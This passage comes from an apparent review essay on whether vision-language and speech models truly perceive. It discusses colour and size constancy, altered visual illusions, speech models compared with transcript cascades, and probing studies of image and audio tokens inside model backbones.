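so a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 12 percentage points higher on average. But size accounted for only 28% of the variation between models. Some small models scored below 0.20, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, exceeded 0.90. The averages therefore describe a typical model of that period and greatly understate what the best ones could do. Sun and colleagues compare the models with one another rather than with people.

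They also ask whether the models have "functional" or merely "correlational" constancy. A model's answer would remain stable under functional constancy because the model separates the object from the viewing conditions, and under correlational constancy because the training data covered many similar pictures. For example, a model might call a wall white at sunset because people usually describe walls as white. Such a model would also say "white" if the wall were really pale orange and the light were neutral.

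Sun and colleagues leave this question open. It is difficult partly because human constancy also relies on what is usually true, as Burge's own account shows, so learning from regularities can't be enough to disqualify a model. A more useful test would use objects whose colour or size the model can't guess, and would include pairs in which the object's pixels are identical but the surroundings show that the lighting differs. A model would have to use the lighting to tell those objects apart.

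### Illusions that have stopped being illusions

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two discs of equal size appear side by side, one surrounded by large discs and the other by small ones. Most people think the one surrounded by small discs is bigger. Vision-language models often correctly answer that the two are equal. But the figure is in many textbooks, usually with an explanation, so a model could give the right answer without comparing the discs.

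Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test called VI-Probe in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* They started with 27 classic illusions of size, colour and orientation, and altered each figure at ten strengths so that the familiar answer became wrong, for instance by making the two central discs in the Ebbinghaus illusion differ in size. They also made control versions of the original and altered figures by removing whatever produces the illusion, such as the surrounding discs.

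The researchers put two opposite questions to each of 15 models about every picture, such as whether the discs are the same and whether they are different. They use three main measures:

- Polarity-flip consistency is the share of pairs in which the model gives opposite answers to the opposite questions, whether or not it is right.
- The template fixation index is the share of pairs in which it gives the same answer to both.
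- The illusion multiplier, R, is the fall in accuracy from original to altered illusions, divided by the corresponding fall for the controls.

GPT-5's answers were consistent on 92.3% of pairs, but they were both right on only 61.2% and both wrong on the other 31.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller model, gave the same answer to both questions 46.8% of the time. It may not have understood the questions, so its mistakes show little about its vision.

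The table gives the percentage of pairs that a model answered entirely correctly.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9 | 15.6 | 89.3 | 24.2 | 0.96 |
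| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 |

For GPT-5, accuracy fell by 87.3 points on the illusions and 44.3 on the controls, a ratio of 1.97. Sun and colleagues explain this as "memory override", meaning that what GPT-5 learned about the illusion in training outweighs what is in the picture. They think perception and memory compete in Claude Opus 4.1, where the two falls were about equal. They attribute the Qwen models' failures mainly to limits in visual processing, since accuracy fell at least as much without the illusion.

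The diagnosis is most convincing for GPT-5. Its accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0 and 5%, worse than random guessing, at every strength of alteration, although people noticed the stronger changes about 95% of the time. GPT-5 could often detect the same kind of difference in the controls. The surrounding discs must therefore have affected its answers, which means it took in enough of the picture to recognise the illusion.

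The other diagnoses depend too much on R. Qwen3-VL-32B's R of 0.96 is close to Claude Opus 4.1's 1.01, yet the two models get different diagnoses. R can also be low because a model did badly on the originals and had little accuracy to lose, as with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The strength experiment gives some independent support for the diagnosis of Opus 4.1, whose accuracy on altered illusions varied with the size of the change. But accuracy on the controls fell as the changes became larger, even though larger changes should be easier to see. This makes the controls a questionable measure of how well the models see.

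A simpler comparison averages each model's scores on the original and altered versions. Because the right answer reverses, a model whose answers didn't depend on the alteration could average at most 50%. All 15 models averaged below 50% on the illusions, and 14 of them averaged above 50% on the controls. So on average, the models could tell the two versions apart without the illusion pattern but not with it. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Sun and colleagues describe as relying on its input more than on memory, averaged 48.1% on the illusions, the same as GPT-5. But GPT-5 nearly always gave the textbook answer, while Haiku's results look more like guessing.

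The researchers also instructed models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. GPT-5's accuracy on altered size illusions then rose by 64 points, which the researchers take as a sign that it could already see the difference. But its accuracy on the originals fell by 84 points, to 16% at most. The results would look much the same if the instruction had simply made GPT-5 answer "different" where it used to answer "the same". The controls are better evidence that it can see such differences.

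### Right answers from wrong descriptions

A model can also answer correctly despite an ordinary mistake about the picture. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2026) examined the reasoning that Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote out for 150 IQ-style puzzles, in which the solver has to continue a pattern of shapes. Among the correct answers, 29% came with reasoning that contained an error about what was in the picture, and only 54.8% came with reasoning free of any errors.

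This could happen if the model miscounts triangles that don't affect the solution, picks the right option by luck, or writes out reasoning that differs from the process that produced its answer. The finding is a good reason not to treat a correct answer as proof of correct perception, but it comes from one model and a small set of puzzles.

Kanade and Ganu then built a larger test of abilities that psychologists assess in people, such as picking out a figure from its background and completing a partly drawn shape. It has 2,612 questions about 1,758 computer-generated images, some flat and some three-dimensional. Fifteen people took part and averaged 95.8% accuracy. The table compares them with the best of 11 models on each flat task.

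| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern in a noisy background | 98.5% | 41.5% (Claude Sonnet 3.5) |
| Judging positions in a grid | 93.3% | 54.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Counting shapes of a given colour | 100% | 88.7% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Counting shapes among clutter | 89.7% | 53.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Reading obscured letters | 84.9% | 53.7% (o3) |
| Matching a group of shapes | 98.2% | 90.7% (Claude Sonnet 3.5) |
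| Completing a shape | 94.7% | 72.8% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

No model came close to people overall. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average on the flat tasks, at 56.0%, and GPT-4o had the highest on the three-dimensional ones, at 55.2%. The paper's summary puts the top models below 50%, which doesn't match these figures. Part of the gap between people and models comes from the design, because Kanade and Ganu set the range of difficulty by finding where GPT-4o began to fail often.

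In the matching task, their test of "form constancy", a model has to choose the matching group of shapes from four options, so random choice would score 25%. The other three options contain slight changes, for instance in size or rotation. Claude Sonnet 3.5's score fell from 90.7% on the flat version to 18.1% on the three-dimensional one, while Llama 3.2 11B's rose from 22.2% to 90.0%. The scores probably depend heavily on details of how the pictures look or how the options appear, since it is hard to believe that each model has form constancy in only one version, and a different one for each model.

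Kanade and Ganu also made the shape-counting task multiple choice, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 41.8%. They conclude that the model exploits cues in the options. But guessing alone could explain the increase. If there were four options, a model that could answer 23.2% of the questions and guessed the rest at random would score 23.2 + 76.8 ÷ 4, or 42.4%.

Training on about 67,000 similar examples raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 40.9% to 51.8%. Models did much worse on objects about as small as one of the encoder's patches.

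The newest systems in these comparisons are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others of their generation, so the scores don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Claude Opus 5.5's 89.0% on CueClash, the spatial-relations test mentioned earlier, suggests that accuracy on plain perceptual questions has improved, but newer models may still give textbook answers to altered illusions. In VI-Probe, GPT-5 scored highest of all the models on the original illusions and lowest on the altered versions.

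### How people get it wrong

People don't have perfect constancy either. Distant objects often look somewhat smaller or larger than they are, and the error is predictable. Under-constancy is the psychologists' term for cases where what we see is a compromise between an object's real properties and its image on the retina. In *On Perceptual Constancy*, Gary Hatfield argues that the function of perception is to produce representations stable enough to guide action, not to achieve full constancy. If he is right, a model could have the kind of constancy that people have without scoring 100% on ConstancyBench.

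Shape is another example. In a 2020 study, Jorge Morales and colleagues asked people to distinguish a flat ellipse from a circle, which was sometimes tilted so that its image on the retina was also an ellipse. *Shape, Perspective, and What Is and Is Not Perceived* (Burge and Burge, 2022) reports from the study's data that people were right 94.6% of the time with a tilted circle and 98.5% with an upright one. It adds that nobody could do the task without cues such as shading or the visible edge of the disc. A model that receives one photograph has fewer cues than a person in the room, who can use both eyes and move around. Some of the model's constancy errors may therefore be due to cues missing from the photograph.

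Human vision also relies on expectations, which produce both its successes and its illusions. Ganson and colleagues describe the psychologist Alan Gilchrist's theory that the visual system treats the brightest surface in view as white. This usually lets us see the right shades of grey in any lighting, but it misleads us when nothing in view is white.

So a model can reasonably use expectations, as long as it changes its answer when the picture clearly contradicts them. If somebody enlarges one disc in the Ebbinghaus figure enough, people see that it is larger, even if the surrounding discs distort how much larger it looks. GPT-5 gave the same answer as it did for the original figure. It was right about the original, which fools most people, but missed an obvious change that they would notice. In this respect, being fooled by the original would have been better evidence that GPT-5 was comparing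 the discs.

Adams and Maher use under-constancy to argue that Burge sets too low a standard. A constancy mechanism can't correct its own errors, just as an open window that ought to be shut can't shut itself. They think a system represents the world in its own right only if it can change its behaviour when it gets something wrong. They suggest that vervet monkeys may qualify, because there is some evidence that adults punish infants for false alarm calls. Burge could answer that the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after we measure them, and that this still counts as misperception. But Adams and Maher would allow the mechanism to count as part of a larger system that can correct itself, such as a person who has measured the lines.

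A vision-language model can also revise an answer when a user objects, but it may be responding to the objection rather than to anything in the picture. To show that it corrected itself by looking, it would have to change its answer when the user was right and keep it when the user was wrong.

### Poor perception and no perception

Many of these failures resemble poor eyesight. A person who can't read the bottom line of an eye chart still sees the chart, and a model that misses patch-sized objects may still detect larger ones. A gradual decline in accuracy as a scene becomes more cluttered also resembles poor eyesight. On Lewis's account, such a model can distinguish fewer scenes, but his conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

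Poor colour constancy is more damaging on Burge's view. If a model's colour answers simply followed the pixels, so that it called a banana orange at every sunset, it would only register colour. The same model might still have constancy for shape. ConstancyBench gives some reason to treat these abilities separately, since average accuracy was about 14 points higher for shape than for colour or size.

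GPT-5's answers to altered illusions are more direct evidence against perception, because a large change in the discs had almost no effect on its answer. If it reports that two plainly unequal discs are equal because the figure resembles a famous one, it hasn't perceived their relative size. But it may still perceive other pictures, or other parts of the same picture. If a psychology student glanced at an altered Ebbinghaus figure and said "they're equal, it's a trick", we would conclude that the student hadn't compared the discs, without doubting that the student could see them.

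We would also expect the student to notice the difference on a second look. The experiment in which GPT-5 was instructed to compare carefully doesn't show that it notices, because its accuracy on the original figures collapsed. High accuracy on both versions at once would be better evidence, since no fixed answer could produce it.

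## Whether speech models listen or transcribe

Researchers who test vision models have to remove or alter the picture, because no text can convey everything a picture shows. Speech allows a closer comparison, since a model can be given the same utterance as sound or as a transcript. If a speech language model gives the same answers as a cascade, in which a language model receives only the transcript, the sound of the voice made no difference to its answers. This could be because the model doesn't use the sound of the voice, or because the words were enough to answer the question.

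### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a colleague comes out of a meeting and says "That went well." The transcript is the same whether they say it in a warm voice and mean it, or in a flat, drawn-out voice and mean the opposite.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, measures what a transcript leaves out by the acoustic surplus,

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y),

where A is the audio, T is the transcript, and Y is the right answer to some question about the utterance. As before, I(A; Y) is the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about Y.

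Let Y be whether the colleague thinks the meeting went well, and suppose they are sincere half the time, which gives Y one bit of uncertainty. The transcript removes none of it, so I(T; Y) is zero. If the tone always reveals what they mean, I(A; Y) and the surplus are both one bit. If the tone is misleading one time in ten, the surplus falls to about 0.53 bits. If Y is instead whether the colleague mentioned a train, the surplus is zero.

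A transcript often reveals part of the tone. If the colleague adds "I'm never speaking to them again," a reader will probably recognise the sarcasm. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) tested how well text alone predicts which words an audiobook narrator stresses. Text models of different sizes and designs all reached about the same accuracy, and access to the speech improved it.

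### Speech models and cascades that share a backbone

Billa compared four speech models (Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemini 2.0 Flash) with cascades. A speech model might differ from a cascade just because their language models reason differently, so for the first three, Billa built the cascade from the speech model's own language-model backbone and Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Gemini's backbone isn't public, so its cascade used a different one.

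A model should be able to do four of the six tasks from the words alone: answering trivia, answering commonsense questions, identifying the topic of a news item, and judging whether a short text is positive or negative. Synthetic voices read the text for these tasks aloud. The other two tasks use natural speech from television. In one, the model names the emotion in lines from *Friends*, and in the other, it decides whether a speaker is being sarcastic. The table gives accuracy in quiet conditions on every task except trivia.

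| Task | Cascade (Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B) | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 85.0% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Sentiment | 88.5% | 85.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% | 89.7% |
| Commonsense | 79.3% | 70.5% | 62.8% | 61.1% | 80.2% |
| Emotion | 51.8% | 39.8% | 43.6% | 30.2% | 51.9% |
| Sarcasm | 60.0% | 57.7% | 52.8% | 61.0% | 68.1% |

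Similar scores can hide different answers, so Billa also measured how often two systems gave the same answer to the same question. The measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Ultravox and its matched cascade reached a kappa of 0.93 on news topics. With four equally common topics, this would mean they gave the same answer about 95% of the time. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic in 96% of cases. For example, both labeled a story about Cisco and Microsoft as business instead of technology. Almost any system would be prone to some of the same errors, but speech models consistently shared more errors with a cascade that had the same backbone than with one that didn't.

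They could also mishear words in the same way. In one commonsense question, both misheard "mountie" as "Amante", missed the clue that the scene was in Canada, and answered New York City instead of Toronto.

Billa describes Ultravox as nearly indistinguishable from its cascade. This doesn't by itself show that Ultravox isn't listening, because a good listener should agree with a good reader when the audio carries almost no information beyond the words. For example, someone who hears the headlines would sort them in much the same way as someone who reads them.

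The emotion and sarcasm tasks are therefore more informative. Ultravox's agreement with its cascade fell to 0.52 and 0.55, so it did process these clips differently from the cascade, but this did not help. Its accuracy on emotion was 12 points below that of the cascade in the table, which used only the words.

Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its matched cascade. Kappa was between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks that can be solved from the words alone, and 0.05 on sarcasm. The sarcasm task was a yes-or-no question, and the model's accuracy was 52.8%, so Billa concludes that it probably used a different strategy from the cascade, but not a better one.

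Gemini did best on sarcasm, eight points ahead of the cascade. It may have used the speakers' tone, or its backbone may be better at recognising a sarcastic line. Its advantage on other tasks was fragile. On sentiment, in a comparison using two of the synthetic voices, Gemini led the cascade by 2.0 points in quiet. When Billa added a babble of other voices as loud as the speaker, Gemini fell 5.6 points behind. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings, so the reversal mainly shows that its training prepared it well for noise.

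### Looking for words inside the model

Billa then examined Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio internally, using three methods that researchers also apply to vision models.

The first is the linear probe, which tests whether a simple formula can predict some property of a recording from a model's embeddings. Researchers collect the model's embeddings h for many recordings at one layer, then choose weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is as close as possible to, say, the pitch of each recording. They then test the formula on recordings they held back. The R² score is 1 if the formula is always exactly right and 0 if it does no better than always giving the average.

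Loudness remained easy to read throughout both models. Between the first and last layers that Billa examined, R² fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 in Ultravox and from 0.92 to 0.86 in Qwen2-Audio. Pitch was harder to read, and its R² fell more, from 0.37 to 0.31 in Ultravox and from 0.63 to 0.48 in Qwen2-Audio.

The logit lens applies a language model's last step to embeddings from earlier layers, so it needs no separately trained formula. In that step, the model multiplies its final embedding by a matrix that gives each vocabulary entry a score, and the highest-scoring entry is the most likely next token. Applying the step to an earlier layer shows what words its embeddings would produce if the model stopped there.

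In the first half of Ultravox's network, almost none of the words decoded at the positions where it receives sound matched the transcript. The share rose to 8% at layer 20 and 34% at layer 31, near the end. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the words included "the House of Commons in July". In Qwen2-Audio, the share peaked at 23%, and the words included fragments in several languages.

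To test whether this rough text was enough to produce Ultravox's answers, Billa gave it to a separate copy of the backbone. The copy classified news topics slightly better than Ultravox did (88.1% against 86.7%), but its accuracy on sentiment was only 51.3%, compared with Ultravox's 84.2%. Ultravox must therefore have had information about the sentences that this text didn't contain. Words that become readable only near the end of the network also have few layers left to affect the answer, so some may be by-products.

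Concept erasure changes a model's embeddings instead of only reading them. The method Billa uses, LEACE, finds the directions in the embeddings from which a linear formula could predict a property, then alters the embeddings as little as possible so that no linear formula can predict it. If the answers get worse, the model seems to need the erased property. The table shows Ultravox's accuracy after several erasures.

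| What Billa erased | News topic | Sentiment | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| 159 directions that predict an utterance's first word | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 159 random directions | 78.9% | 84.6% | 18.9% | 51.2% |
| Two directions that predict pitch and loudness | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.7% | 53.2% |

Billa takes the second row as evidence that text representations are necessary for the model's answers, but the scores are too low to support that. A model that had only lost the ability to tell what the speaker said could still guess, and would get about half of the sentiment questions right. A score of zero suggests that the model could no longer give a usable answer. Billa erased the text directions on every pass through the model, including those that generated the answer, and the model presumably needs those directions to write its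 answer in words. Erasing them only where the sound enters would be a fairer test of whether the model turns speech into text.

In the last row, erasing pitch and loudness lowered Ultravox's score by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm, which suggests that it makes little use of tone. But the same erasure lowered its score by 13 points on news topics and 16 on sentiment, where pitch should be irrelevant. Billa suggests that the directions may have captured artefacts of the synthetic voices that read those texts. Qwen2-Audio's score fell 18 points on emotion, so it may depend more on sound. Billa adds that linear methods miss anything a model encodes in a more complicated way, and that results from two models may not hold for others.

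### When the tone and the words disagree

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, separated words from tone more directly. Their test, LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion. In some recordings, an actor says something neutral, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in an angry or happy voice. In others, the words and tone either match or conflict, as in sarcasm. The rest contain only laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds. Five of the six models they tested accept audio, and the table shows how those five did without a transcript.

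| System | Neutral words | Words match tone | Words conflict with tone | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% | 37.6% | 36.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 30.7% | 35.8% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3% | 42.4% | 37.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0% | 36.6% | 38.5% | 22.7% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 16.9% | 26.5% | 39.0% | 32.6% |

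Gemini 2.5 Pro made some use of tone. It got 34.9% of the neutral sentences right, compared with the 12.8% expected if it had given the same mix of answers at random. But on sarcastic speech, no model did better than always giving the most common answer. The models tended to label sarcastic clips as ridicule or frustration, whatever the speaker's actual emotion, so they seem to have detected a conflict without identifying what it meant.

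Adding a transcript of the neutral words lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%. The recording was the same, so the written words must have made the model rely less on the voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy instead rose to 41.7%.

Chen and colleagues compare the models' scores with guessing rather than with human scores. The clips last 3.5 seconds on average, and people would probably find some of them hard too, so it is hard to say how poor a score of 35% is.

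### Whether newer models use more of the sound

*ESCUCHA* (López, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 questions about Spanish recordings from YouTube, including interviews with people with speech affected by a stroke or motor neurone disease. A trained linguist answered 90.1% correctly. The best model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, scored 74.4%, and the other five audio models scored between 49% and 53%. A small text model given Whisper's transcripts scored 60.0%, higher than those five. It scored 41.0% from the questions alone, so the transcripts added 19 points.

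Qwen3-Omni may outperform the cascade partly because it uses the sound itself, but its language model is also much larger than the cascade's. About half the questions test whether a model recognised particular words or phrases, which favours the cascade. López and colleagues don't give separate scores for questions about tone or speaker, and the test doesn't cover background sounds such as traffic.

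Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, address these gaps with 92 tasks from six existing tests. They measure how much a recording adds to its own words in two ways:

S = accuracy with the original recording − accuracy with a synthetic voice reading its transcript

H = accuracy with transcript and recording − accuracy with the transcript alone

Both of these comparisons keep the words, whereas comparing a recording with silence would remove the words as well as the voice. Synthetic speech may mislead a model and a transcript may distract it, but the two are unlikely to produce the same false result. The table gives the average for 19 models with public weights and the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

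| What the question is about | Open models: accuracy | Open models: S and H | Gemini 3.1 Pro: accuracy | Gemini 3.1 Pro: S and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words | 76.9% | Close to 0 | 90.2% | Close to 0 |
| The whole recording, such as the speaker's emotion or the background | 46.7% | 9.8 and 8.0 points | 75.3% | 27.7 and 23.8 points |
| Patterns within it, such as which word the speaker stressed | 33.5% | 3.1 and 2.7 points | 75.4% | 26.4 and 22.6 points |

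Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers clearly depend on more than the words, so not all speech models only transcribe. But that is still a fair description of many open models when the question is about stress or intonation.

Some sounds still have little effect on speech models. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) reports that models detected pain almost perfectly when speakers put it into words, but performed at chance when they had to detect it in a voice reading neutral sentences.

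*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested whether the sound of a call changes what a voice system does. In each of 182 scenarios, the caller's words stay the same, but a difference in sound changes the right action. One caller places a bet in a child's voice. Another agrees to let a utility company disconnect service while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The four leading systems all identified the monitor when asked about the sound, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway, and none applied the protective hold that the rules require.

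Mangla tested 28 systems in September 2026, 23 of which could also work from a transcript. A system passed if it gained more than a cascade did from hearing a call instead of reading it. Eleven passed, including only one of the seven commercial live voice agents that could take this test. Nearly all the success came from scenarios whose instructions stated the relevant rule. When the rule was missing, a system may have heard a caller sobbing but not known to offer a payment plan, which would be a failure of judgement rather than hearing.

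Most of the voices were synthetic, and nobody had checked most of the clips to see whether people could hear the intended cue. In the clips they did rate, listeners identified the cue 78% of the time, compared with the 26% expected from guessing.

### Information that models carry but don't use

Several studies have found a similar gap inside the models. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, used recordings of people saying the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy, sad and whispering. Linear probes on the audio encoders identified the style 82 to 85% of the time. When Koduru and colleagues asked the models to describe the tone, Qwen2.5-Omni was right 53.7% of the time, Chroma-4B 22.6% and Qwen2-Audio 19.7%. Chance is 14.3%.

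Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 94% of the whispered clips, while Qwen2-Audio recognised 1%. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, even when the speaker was laughing. Qwen2-Audio also based its descriptions mostly on the words, which supports Billa's suspicion that its disagreement with a cascade didn't come from better listening.

One of the encoders in this study came from Whisper, which was trained only to write transcripts. A probe could still identify the speaking style from the encoder's last layer with about 83% accuracy. So even if a probe can detect tone in a model's embeddings, that doesn't show that the model uses it.

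Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, therefore changed the embeddings as well as reading them. In one experiment, they took the average difference between a model's embeddings for angry and neutral speech and added it just before the model answered. Before this change, Qwen2.5-Omni had recognised 37% of the angry clips. With a large enough addition, it labelled all of them angry, but also some of the neutral clips. The change had made the model more likely to answer "angry" without helping it to distinguish angry speech from neutral speech.

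The most extreme case was DeSTA2.5-Audio, which had to classify sentences as questions or statements by their intonation. The two were perfectly separable in its late layers, but it answered "statement" every time unless the prompt described the intonation in words.

Retraining seems to work better than such edits. Peng, Nuchged and Yao added small sets of extra weights to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and trained them on about 104,000 examples, mostly about voices and intonation. Accuracy on questions about patterns within a recording rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and S rose from 1.8 to 38.9 points. The model answered questions about the words as well as before. The training examples had the same formats as many of the test questions, which surely helped, but better guessing alone wouldn't have increased the benefit of the original recording so much. The model apparently received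 the information before training but failed to use it.

### If a model turns sound into words

Even a speech model that only turned sound into words internally would have to recognise "mug" whether a child or a man with a cold said it, at any speed and in any accent. To do this, it would have to separate the word from the speaker's voice. This resembles the constancy that Burge treats as the mark of perception.

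A model that transcribes internally could perceive what someone says without perceiving how they say it. Recognising words is one kind of listening, so listening and transcribing are not opposites. The same argument applies to Whisper. A cascade as a whole might perceive speech, although its language model would receive only a transcript. Ultravox recognises speech and processes language in one network, but this may not matter much if its later layers use little except the words.

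People also remember the meaning of a sentence better than its exact wording. In 1967, the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played recorded passages to people and then asked whether a sentence matched one they had heard. After about half a minute of further speech, they usually noticed a change in meaning but often missed a change in wording that kept the meaning. Sachs did not test memory for voices, and people do retain something of a voice. Later experiments found that they recognise a repeated word better when the same speaker says it.

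But forgetting how someone sounded is different from never responding to it. Chen and colleagues cite research in which listeners relied mainly on a speaker's tone to recognise sarcasm. A person who hears a colleague say "That went well" may forget the tone by the evening, but they have already used it to interpret the remark. A speech model can keep all the sound tokens in its context and still answer according to the words rather than the tone.

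### What sound and text comparisons can't separate

If a model answers better from a recording than from its transcript, something in the sound affected the answer, but not necessarily the speaker's voice. A clip from a television comedy, for example, may include audience laughter, which a model that cannot interpret tone could use to identify a sarcastic line. Recordings in which the same speaker says the same words in different ways avoid this problem, but they usually rely on actors, whose anger may be easier to recognise than other people's.

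In most of these tests, the model also answers just one question about one finished recording. Peng, Nuchged and Yao point out that a system listening while it speaks has to respond to a pause or a change of tone before the other person has finished. Their results don't show whether models such as Moshi do this.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model had heard the caller's tone or read a description of it. When Mangla added a written description of the caller's delivery to the transcript, a text-only model chose the right action on 76% of the emotional calls for which the instructions omitted the relevant rule. No system that received the audio without such a description got more than 57%.

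## What happens to image tokens inside the model

Probes could detect a speaker's tone inside speech models that then described it wrongly, and researchers have found similar gaps in vision-language models. Researchers have also studied whether image tokens stay visual after entering the backbone or turn into something like words. If they turned into words immediately, a vision-language model would resemble a cascade with a captioning program in place of the speech recogniser.

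### What the backbone stores about a picture

At every layer, the backbone stores a key and a value for each image token. Attention uses the key to find the token and passes the value on to the words. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues measured how much information about a picture these values contain. They studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mainly LLaVA-OneVision, a later relative of LLaVA-1.5.

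For most of the study, they tried to do six visual tasks using only the stored values, without asking the models any questions. In semantic correspondence, for instance, they could take the value for a patch that shows a bird's beak and search a photograph of another bird for the patch with the most similar value. If that patch also shows a beak, the values contain information about the parts of birds. The table compares the best values in LLaVA-OneVision's backbone with what the backbone receives from the projector. The last column is for SigLIP, the image encoder, before LLaVA-OneVision's developers trained it further. Higher scores are better.

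| Task | Input to the backbone | Best values in the backbone | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating an object from its background | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Finding a similar object in several pictures | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Finding the patches that show a named kind of object | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Finding the object that a phrase describes | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Matching parts of objects between pictures | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
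| Following an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

Multimodal training seems to have made the encoder worse at all six tasks, and the backbone made up for the loss on only three. The backbone can make the information it receives about the scene easier to use, but it can't add any. The comparison slightly favours the backbone because the middle column gives the best result from any part of any layer.

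The values became more useful for separating objects up to layers 14 and 15, then much less useful. They became more useful for matching parts in layers 7 to 10, then steadily less useful. Liu and colleagues suggest that the later layers shift to producing text.

The researchers also tried to improve the models' perception by blocking image keys that are almost the same whatever the picture shows. When they stopped text tokens from attending to these keys in the last ten layers, LLaVA-OneVision's score on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't there, rose from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking such keys in the early layers made the model much worse. The keys in the late layers therefore probably hold artefacts instead of information about the scene, although a gain of three points is modest.

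Putting text before the picture also changed the results, because image tokens can draw on earlier words. Without text, the values scored 63.4 at picking out the objects in the picture. An accurate sentence saying that the picture showed a highway at night raised the score to 68.2, while a false one about a city street in daytime lowered it to 62.1. On the other tasks, an accurate sentence raised the score by less than a point.

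Philosophers disagree about whether people's beliefs can change what they see. In a model like this, text can change how the backbone represents an image. Anyone who thinks perception must be independent of such influences would have to locate it in the encoder, which never receives the text.

### Whether image tokens turn into words

Researchers can look for words in an image token by finding the entry in the model's vocabulary whose starting embedding is most similar. They can also use the logit lens, which Billa used on speech. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue against comparing image tokens with fixed word embeddings, as both methods do, because a word's embedding changes as the model processes it in context. They gave language models about three million image captions and stored the words' embeddings at several layers. They then found the five stored embeddings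 most similar to each image token. For example, one token from a picture of a tower matched "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks".

GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the picture. Across 15 vision-language models, the new method gave a fitting word for an average of 68% of image tokens, compared with 32% for the vocabulary method and 24% for the logit lens. GPT-5's judgments agreed fairly well with human annotators'.

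The standard was generous, since a word could count if it described something elsewhere in the picture or had only a conceptual connection to the patch. Some of the advantage over the older methods may also come from the fact that captions are full of words for visible things, while a model's vocabulary includes fragments such as "ing". But the result also held with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text. In that case, only the projector had learned from captions.

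When image tokens entered the model, they resembled the representations of words in its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16, more than the representations of words at the input. Image tokens therefore seem to start in a form that words reach only after several layers of processing.

A token that is close to a word may still contain other visual detail. A patch of a clock face may be closest to "clocks" whatever time the clock shows, and the time may still be recoverable from the rest of the embedding, much as a person who recognises a clock still sees its hands. Liu and colleagues could match a part of one object with the same part of another using values from inside the backbone, which would be hard if each value contained only a label. *Perceiving Beyond Language Priors* (2025) reports that backbones learn to associate patches with meaningful words without being trained to do so.

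*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compares how a model handles the same task, such as counting, in pictures and in text. The researchers copied the activity of one component from one run of the model into another and measured how much the answer changed. The most influential components make up a circuit, and the researchers kept the smallest circuits that reproduced over 80% of the model's behaviour on their measure. Pictures and text relied on different circuits. This is some evidence that pictures keep a distinct role, but a model might also use different circuits for Roman and Arabic numerals, which are two ways of writing the same number.

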